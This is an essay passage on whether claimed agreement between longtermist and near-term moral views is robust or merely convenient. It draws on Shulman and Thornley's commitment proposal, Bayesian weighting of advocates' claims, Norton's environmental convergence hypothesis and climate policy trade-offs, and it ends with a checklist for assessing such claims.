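How a funder scores its grants is the best evidence of whether a new label reflects new reasons. Open Philanthropy once said that it tended to judge longtermist grants by how much they raised the probability of "a very long-lasting, positive future". If a renamed team still uses that measure, its reasons have not changed. A team that now counts deaths prevented in the next few decades does have new reasons, and some of its grants should change too.

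A later, more conspicuous name change had little to do with longtermism. In November 2025, the whole of Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving (2025) said it wanted to help more funders increase their impact, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) likewise mentions a "growing multidonor orientation". For most of its history it had worked as outsourced staff for a single foundation, according to Coefficient Giving's *The story behind our new name*, and the old name no longer seemed to fit. Coefficient Giving said its relationship with effective altruism would not change.

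### Agreeing on a policy for different reasons

People can also agree on what to do without claiming that their reasons converge. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an incompletely theorized agreement in a 1995 article. Judges who disagree about the purpose of the law often agree on who should win a case. Similarly, one person may want to protect a rare frog because she values nature for its own sake, and another because its skin might yield a drug. They can vote for the same law without settling whose reason is right.

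Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI in *Bridging the gap* (2021). Researchers working on AI's present harms and those worried about its long-term dangers often seemed to belong to separate camps. Stix and Maas proposed that the two groups cooperate on selected policies both had reason to want, while each kept its own outlook.

Most of Lewis's suspicion doesn't apply to an agreement of this kind, because the policy only has to be acceptable by each standard, not the best by each. The measures Engagious tested are good candidates. They included government tests of AI systems, compulsory reports of dangerous incidents and a way to switch a system off in a crisis. A longtermist, a worried parent and a conservative who distrusts technology companies could all support these measures and be open about why.

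Disagreement starts over the details, because a testing law must specify what the testers look for. The parent may want to know how a chatbot treats a lonely fourteen-year-old, and the longtermist whether a model would resist being switched off. If the testers can't afford to do both properly, people who campaigned together for the law will lobby against each other over how to apply it. Agreement on a law also leaves open how much the government should spend, which is where longtermists and everyone else differ most.

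### A promise to stop

In response to that disagreement, Shulman and Thornley propose that longtermists commit, in politics, to asking only for what passes a cost-benefit test, plus whatever citizens would willingly pay for the sake of future generations. Longtermists would keep to this even after the government had funded everything that passes, when they would still think more should be done. They also would not lobby in private for something different from what they ask for in public.

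The argument is partly moral, since longtermists have reason to respect what their fellow citizens want, and partly strategic. People alive now may fear that longtermists with political power would sacrifice them for small gains to later generations, and may therefore shut longtermists out of politics altogether. Both sides would then be worse off. Shulman and Thornley compare this to Parfit's puzzle about a man stranded in the desert. A driver would take him home for a reward, but his money is at home, and once he is there he will have no selfish reason to pay. The driver can see this in his face and leaves him behind, but would rescue him if the man could bind himself to pay.

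Longtermists could keep the promise and still win people over openly. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of people thought extinction uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that killed 80% of humanity. The figure was 50% among people asked to consider the long-term consequences, and 77% when people were also asked to suppose that future lives would be much better than ours. So although the public dislikes the label "longtermism", many people respond to the reasoning behind it. Advocates who believe that reasoning have less need to hide it than the message tests suggest.

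A promise is evidence of sincerity only if it has a downside for people who don't mean it. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that an advocate would drop cost-benefit analysis as soon as it stopped supporting her position. If promising not to has no downside, she will promise either way, so you learn nothing. If keeping the promise would require a sacrifice, so that 80% of sincere advocates would make it but only 20% of insincere ones, her making it should raise your confidence in her sincerity from 50% to 80%.

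In the United States, a longtermist who promises to ask for no more than the package allows gives up almost nothing at present. Shulman and Thornley put worldwide spending on catastrophic AI risk at less than $100 million a year, based on an estimate for 2020, while their package would allow up to $1 billion a year for AI alone. The promise would restrict longtermists much sooner in Britain, which has about a fifth as many people and whose government values a life at roughly £2 million. On the same cautious assumptions, the package would be worth only about $50 billion to Britain but cost nearly $400 billion, so a British longtermist who kept her word could not ask her government to pay for it alone.

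The test is also easy to manipulate, because nobody knows how much risk a given project removes. An advocate who chooses the estimate can make almost any project pass. Her promise would be more credible if she published her estimates before she knew which projects needed them, or accepted estimates from someone with no stake in the answer. And no one can make the promise on behalf of all longtermists, some of whom may never have agreed to it.

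A strong longtermist is also tempted like the man in the desert. Once she has political influence, her theory may imply that a small reduction in extinction risk is worth more than her reputation for keeping promises. Shulman and Thornley therefore want the rule written into executive orders and statutes, where it doesn't depend on anybody's character, though a later president can revoke an executive order.

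Nora could make a smaller promise to the parents. She could tell them how much her project expects to spend for each living person it saves, and promise to advise them to buy bednets instead if that figure ever rises above the cost of saving a life with bednets. She would lose donations if she followed through, and the parents could check whether she did.

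## Weighing the evidence and avoiding false accusations

Until Nora's promise is tested, the parents have to decide how far to trust her. Suppose she tells them that her project is the best use of their money both for people alive now and for future generations. They can't check every estimate behind this, so they have to combine how likely the claim was to be true before she spoke with how reliable she is. The standard way to do this is Bayes' rule.

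### What an advocate's word is worth

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 projects whose advocates might make Nora's claim, 200 (20%) really are best on both views. Advocates of those 200 make the claim 95% of the time, which gives 190 true claims. If advocates of the other 800 make it half the time, they add 400 false claims. Only 190 of the 590 claims are then true, so hearing the claim raises the chance that a project is best on both views from 20% to about 32%. If advocates of the other 800 make it only 5% of the time, there are 40 false claims, and the chance rises from 20% to about 83%.

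In general, let *p* be the chance that the claim is true before anyone speaks, *t* the chance of a report if it is true, and *f* the chance of a report if it is false. After a report, the chance that the claim is true is

*pt* ÷ (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

These figures are illustrative. Nobody has measured how often advocates make false reports, and for one project among hundreds, 20% would be far too high a starting point.

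An advocate with a motive to claim agreement will often claim it even when it is false, which raises *f* but doesn't change *p*. In the worst case, she would claim agreement whether or not it was real, so *t* and *f* are equal and her report leaves the chance at 20% rather than lowering it to zero. Similarly, if Eleanor discovers that Oliver would praise the opera however good or bad it was, she should go back to what she thought before he spoke.

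When a biased advocate admits that the two views disagree, the admission is strong evidence that they do. Suppose Nora belongs to the group that claims agreement half the time when it is false, and she tells the parents that the two views disagree about her project. Only 10 of the 200 advocates whose projects are best on both views would not claim agreement, compared with 400 of the other 800. The chance that her project is best on both views therefore falls to 10 in 410, or about 2%.

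Now suppose Nora claims only that her project is good on both views. This claim is much more likely to be true before we hear from her, say 80%. The table compares the two claims, still assuming that advocates report a true claim 95% of the time.

| Claim | Chance beforehand | After a report, if *f* is 50% | After a report, if *f* is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project is best on both views | 20% | 32% | 83% |
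| Both views call the project good | 80% | 88% | 99% |

Doubts about Nora's honesty change the parents' confidence in the strong claim by about 50 percentage points, but their confidence in the weak claim by only about 10. The parents could ignore her altogether and still be 80% confident in the weak claim, so they can support a sensible testing law without investigating her motives.

The rate of false reports also depends on who is speaking. Lewis doubted that a vegan diet could be best for taste as well as for animals. One commenter, who isn't vegan, replied that vegan dishes are the safest choice in an unfamiliar cuisine for taste alone, and was suspicious of how often people doubted this claim. A vegan campaigner might say that vegan food tastes best even if it didn't, but someone who also eats meat has less reason to, so the commenter's statement deserves more weight.

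### Combining several checks

Evidence is easier to combine as odds. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. Each report multiplies the odds by *t* ÷ *f*, which is 1.9 for the unreliable advocates and 19 for the reliable ones. If a second unreliable advocate independently reports agreement, the odds rise to about 3.6 to 4, or a 47% chance.

Agreement is much stronger evidence when the sources' errors are independent. Castellani's *Convergence strategies for theory assessment* discusses the physicist Jean Perrin's case for the existence of atoms, which relied on thirteen different procedures that all gave the same result for Avogadro's number (the number of particles in a standard quantity of a substance). Thirteen advocates as unreliable as those above would raise a 20% chance to 99.9% if their errors were independent. But if all thirteen took their estimate of what safety research achieves from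 the same old guess, their agreement would be little stronger evidence than the view of one advocate.

The other checks help to set the values in the formula. The value of *p* depends on how surprising agreement would be and whether a common cause explains it. An advocate's history and her answers to hard cases help to estimate *f*. Suppose the parents think Nora is equally likely to be careful, with a false-report rate of 5%, or careless, with a rate of 50%. The average is 27.5%, so her claim would raise the chance to 46%. Now suppose she first volunteers that a pause of several decades would probably be bad for people alive now, and this makes the parents 80% sure that she is careful. The average falls to 14%, and her claim raises the chance to 63%.

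It is easy to count the same doubt twice. Someone who starts at 20% because agreement would be a coincidence shouldn't lower the result again for the same reason. Favourable evidence can also be counted twice. If the parents do the break-even calculation with Nora's own estimate of how much risk her project removes, the result mostly restates her report.

### Hunters, birdwatchers and the convergence hypothesis

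Nobody has counted how often claimed agreement between moral views holds up under scrutiny, but environmental ethics has a long-running example. Since the 1970s, many philosophers in that field have held that nature has value apart from its usefulness to people. In 1973 Richard Routley imagined the last man on Earth destroying every remaining animal and plant. This seems permissible under a purely human-centred ethics, so Routley concluded that we need a different ethics.

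Bryan Norton replied in a 1991 book that the dispute matters much less for policy than philosophers suppose. His convergence hypothesis, which Norton (1997) restated in *Convergence and Contextualism*, is that anyone who considers all human values, present and future, will choose policies that a reasonable person who believes nature has value of its own can also accept. He expected this agreement because both sides need ecosystems to stay healthy for generations. In *Unity among Environmentalists*, Minteer recounts Norton's example of wetlands, which both hunters and birdwatchers have campaigned to protect.

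Norton also described how such an alliance can end. Two people oppose a strip mine in a wilderness, one because the place is sacred and the other because the public enjoys visiting it. After they stop the mine, the second may join the local chamber of commerce in asking for a larger car park. The first will oppose the car park because easy access would degrade the place.

The philosopher J. Baird Callicott called the hypothesis "dead wrong". Rolston, in *Converging versus Reconstituting Environmental Ethics*, gives cases against it. Two to three million ducks and geese used to die each year after swallowing spent lead shot. Ducks breed so fast that this barely affected their total number. Hunters still had plenty to shoot, and they resisted switching to steel shot for decades. Rolston thinks the birds' suffering had to count for its own sake before the policy would change. In Nepal, the army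 keeps poor farmers from settling in a national park that shelters tigers. Rolston supports this, but expects that the region's people would vote to get rid of the tigers if they could.

Rolston's deeper objection is that Norton gets agreement by changing what people are supposed to want. Sheep farmers in Norway want fewer wolves. Norton answers that a place without wolves would deprive later generations of a real experience of wilderness, so the farmers' own interests, properly understood, favour wolves. Rolston says Norton wins "by ever moving the goalposts further out". The criticism is a little harsh, since people care about wild places and their grandchildren. But if Norton treats every conflict as proof that someone has misunderstood their own interests, no evidence could count against his hypothesis.

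Norton insists that evidence could refute his convergence hypothesis. In *Contextualism and Norton's Convergence Hypothesis* (1995), Brian Steverson had argued that Norton's case-by-case method could not guarantee the protection of every species, which he thought anyone who values nature for its own sake would demand. For part of his argument, Steverson imagined a world in which people knew almost everything about biology. Norton replied that his hypothesis concerns real policies, so an imaginary world can't refute it. That is fair, but it doesn't show that the hypothesis holds in real cases. Norton himself conceded that the interests of humans and other species only "usually converge". Stenmark (2002), in *The Relevance of Environmental Ethical Theories for Policy Making*, rejects the hypothesis partly because different ethical views set different goals for policymakers.

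Surveys give Norton some support. *Convergence in environmental values* (2000) reports that a study of Vermont residents' attitudes to national forest policy supports a "generalized version" of his hypothesis. *Values, Ethics, and Attitudes Toward National Forest Management* (Manning, Valliere and Minteer, 1999) reports 612 replies to a survey about the state's Green Mountain National Forest. People agreed much more readily that the forest should serve many purposes than about which should come first. On a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree), the idea that managers should aim for a wide range of benefits instead of timber alone scored 1.84. A statement that gave local communities' economic vitality the highest priority scored 3.24, close to neutral.

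Respondents' values and ethical beliefs also explained about 60% of the variation in their attitudes to forest policy. If people with different values all wanted the same policies, their values would explain very little. But some of the variation may only be in how strongly people favoured the same policies. Respondents also tended to agree with both human-centred and nature-centred statements, so there weren't two separate camps to compare.

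Norton also concluded that environmentalists would do better to rely on human-centred arguments, but a later experiment casts doubt on this. In *Conservation for nature and wildlife’s sake*, Yehle tested reasons for two policies, larger conservation areas and infrastructure for wildlife, on 1,604 Americans. Reasons based on nature's own value won more support than reasons based on its usefulness to people. This gives AI safety advocates reason to doubt that the less philosophical argument must persuade more people, though it doesn't test whether the two ethical views lead to the same policies.

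Sometimes moral views agree because one has changed the other. A commenter on Lewis's essay cited the philosopher Joshua Greene's suggestion that campaigns against serious harms change what people find intuitively wrong. Drunk driving now seems wrong even when nobody gets hurt, partly because of groups such as Mothers Against Drunk Driving. People who judge by harm and people who judge by intuition may therefore agree more than they once did. Their agreement is real, but they didn't reach it independently. The same is true if longtermists persuade people alive now to care about humanity's survival.

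### Clean air and the climate

Climate policy gives a simpler comparison because we can measure progress on both aims, clean air and a stable climate. Burning less coal reduces both carbon emissions and the smoke that damages people's lungs, so someone who cares about either has reason to support it. But switching from coal to natural gas cuts air pollution about fifteenfold and carbon emissions only about twofold. Removing sulphur from diesel may be even better for people's lungs, while doing little for the climate. So the best measure for clean air can be a rather poor one for the climate, even though burning fuel contributes to both problems.

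Meat substitutes are a similar case. People who want to limit climate change and people who want to prevent animal suffering would both welcome a good substitute, but they would want a laboratory to work on different products. Replacing beef does the most for the climate, because cattle cause so much warming. Someone who wants to prevent animal suffering would probably start with chicken, because so many birds are farmed.

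Another commenter on Lewis's essay applied its warning to foreign aid. The commenter argued that it may be better to fund the best project for reducing poverty and the best project for reducing emissions than to look for projects that do both, even if that means helping a poor country build gas power plants. For the climate, the commenter suggested paying Brazil to protect its rainforest, at about $13 per ton of carbon dioxide.

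One of the commenter's own examples, a randomised trial in Uganda, complicates this. Paying farmers to keep their forests standing prevented emissions at $0.46 per ton. On those figures, the scheme cut emissions much more cheaply than the Brazilian one, while also giving money to poor farmers. A single trial may not predict the cost of a national programme, and the payments may not have been the best way to reduce poverty. Still, dismissing the Ugandan scheme merely because it served two aims would have meant missing a very cheap way to prevent emissions.

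### When the warning is overused

One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that people rely far too heavily on Lewis's essay, which the critic considered speculative and not based on any real cases. The critic pointed out that some of the best climate charities also seem to be among the best at reducing air pollution, that deworming seems to help children's education, and that cell-grown meat could help both the climate and animals.

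The main reply was that these examples show that one option can benefit two aims, but not that it is the best option for both, as the figures for coal, diesel, beef and chicken illustrate. Another participant added that the deworming example may not involve a second aim, since its effect on later earnings, presumably through education, was a main reason for recommending it.

The critic then agreed that one option is very unlikely to be best for two aims, and made a narrower claim. If good evidence shows that something is best for one aim, we should expect it to do well for related aims too. This expectation hardly matters where there is good evidence about the related aim, but it should carry much more weight for the far future, where evidence is thin. For instance, healthier people might build richer and more stable countries, which might cope better with a catastrophe.

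This is a reasonable argument, but it doesn't help AI safety much. It starts from strong evidence that something works, which bednets have and most safety research lacks. It therefore gives some support to the poverty campaigners Lewis criticised, but only for ranking their charities high on a longtermist's list, not first.

The opposite mistake is to assume that the best causes on the two views can never overlap. One writer thought effective altruists often made this mistake, and noted that Open Philanthropy's grants for the long term and for global health didn't seem to overlap at all. Some overlap is likely even by chance. If you pick the top ten of the same hundred options by two unrelated standards, the lists will share at least one option about two times in three. A complete separation may have more to do with how a funder divides its staff than with ethics.

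Suspicion can also make people stop reading too soon. One reader of *Convergence thesis between longtermism and neartermism* thought most of it was motivated reasoning and nearly gave up, but was glad to have reached the author's own doubts near the end.

People can also keep their old cause for reasons that have nothing to do with convergence. In *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, Lewis mentions someone who still supports poverty charities because she rejects the moral case for the far future, or because far more people agree about fighting tropical disease than about AI. Neither reason depends on poverty charities being best on every view. A commenter similarly defended some animal advocates who fear that humanity will spread suffering through space and want to widen people's concern for animals first. They may be wrong, but they aren't necessarily making excuses for a cause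 they already had.

Even when suspicion is justified, an accusation often achieves little. If Eleanor tells Oliver that he is biased towards opera, he can reply that she is biased against it because she values only what she can count, and neither can easily prove the point. Lewis recommends that she usually keep talking to him, because she may have misjudged him, other people may be listening, and even a biased person may know something useful. Lewis accepts that a busy person may sometimes ignore a partisan source. That is sensible if *t* and *f* are nearly equal, since the source then provides very little information.

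Another commenter proposed making it easier for people to admit what they care about. If Oliver could say that he gives to the opera because he loves it, he would have less need to claim that his giving is also best for human welfare. Likewise, an AI safety advocate who was open about her main motive could make the smaller claim that her work also does some good for people alive now, and the parents would have much less reason to doubt her.

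### A checklist for claimed agreement

1. Write down exactly what the advocate says both views recommend, including the amount of money and the alternatives. It points to robustness if she defends the same claim throughout. It points to convenience if she says "best" to donors and retreats to "good" when somebody objects.

2. Before looking at her evidence, decide how likely agreement was and look for a common cause. One fact that explains both verdicts, such as a lower chance of extinction in the next twenty years, points to robustness. A separate story for each view points to convenience.

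3. Redo the arithmetic for people alive now, using somebody else's estimate of what the next dollar would achieve. If the project still beats bednets when that estimate is several times lower than hers, the agreement is robust in this respect. If it wins only on her own figure, or only for the first billion dollars, the agreement may be merely convenient.

4. Ask about a choice on which the views should differ, such as a refuge or a pause of several decades. An advocate who accepts the difference is probably judging the two views separately. If she finds a new reason each time, or keeps widening what counts as an interest of living people, she probably isn't.

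5. Find out who believes in the agreement and how they came to it. Support from well-informed people who never accepted longtermism points to robustness, especially if they made their own estimates. Be more doubtful if nearly all the support comes from people who had already chosen AI safety.

6. Compare the reason she gives with what she asks for. If her listeners would still agree after hearing her real motive, her argument is sound enough for its purpose. If she needs them not to know it, she is relying on convenience.

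7. Combine the results with Bayes' rule, counting each piece of evidence once. A robust claim stays likely even if you assume that she would make it half the time when it was false. If the chance falls back to where it started once you stop taking her word for it, treat the claim as unproven, not as refuted.
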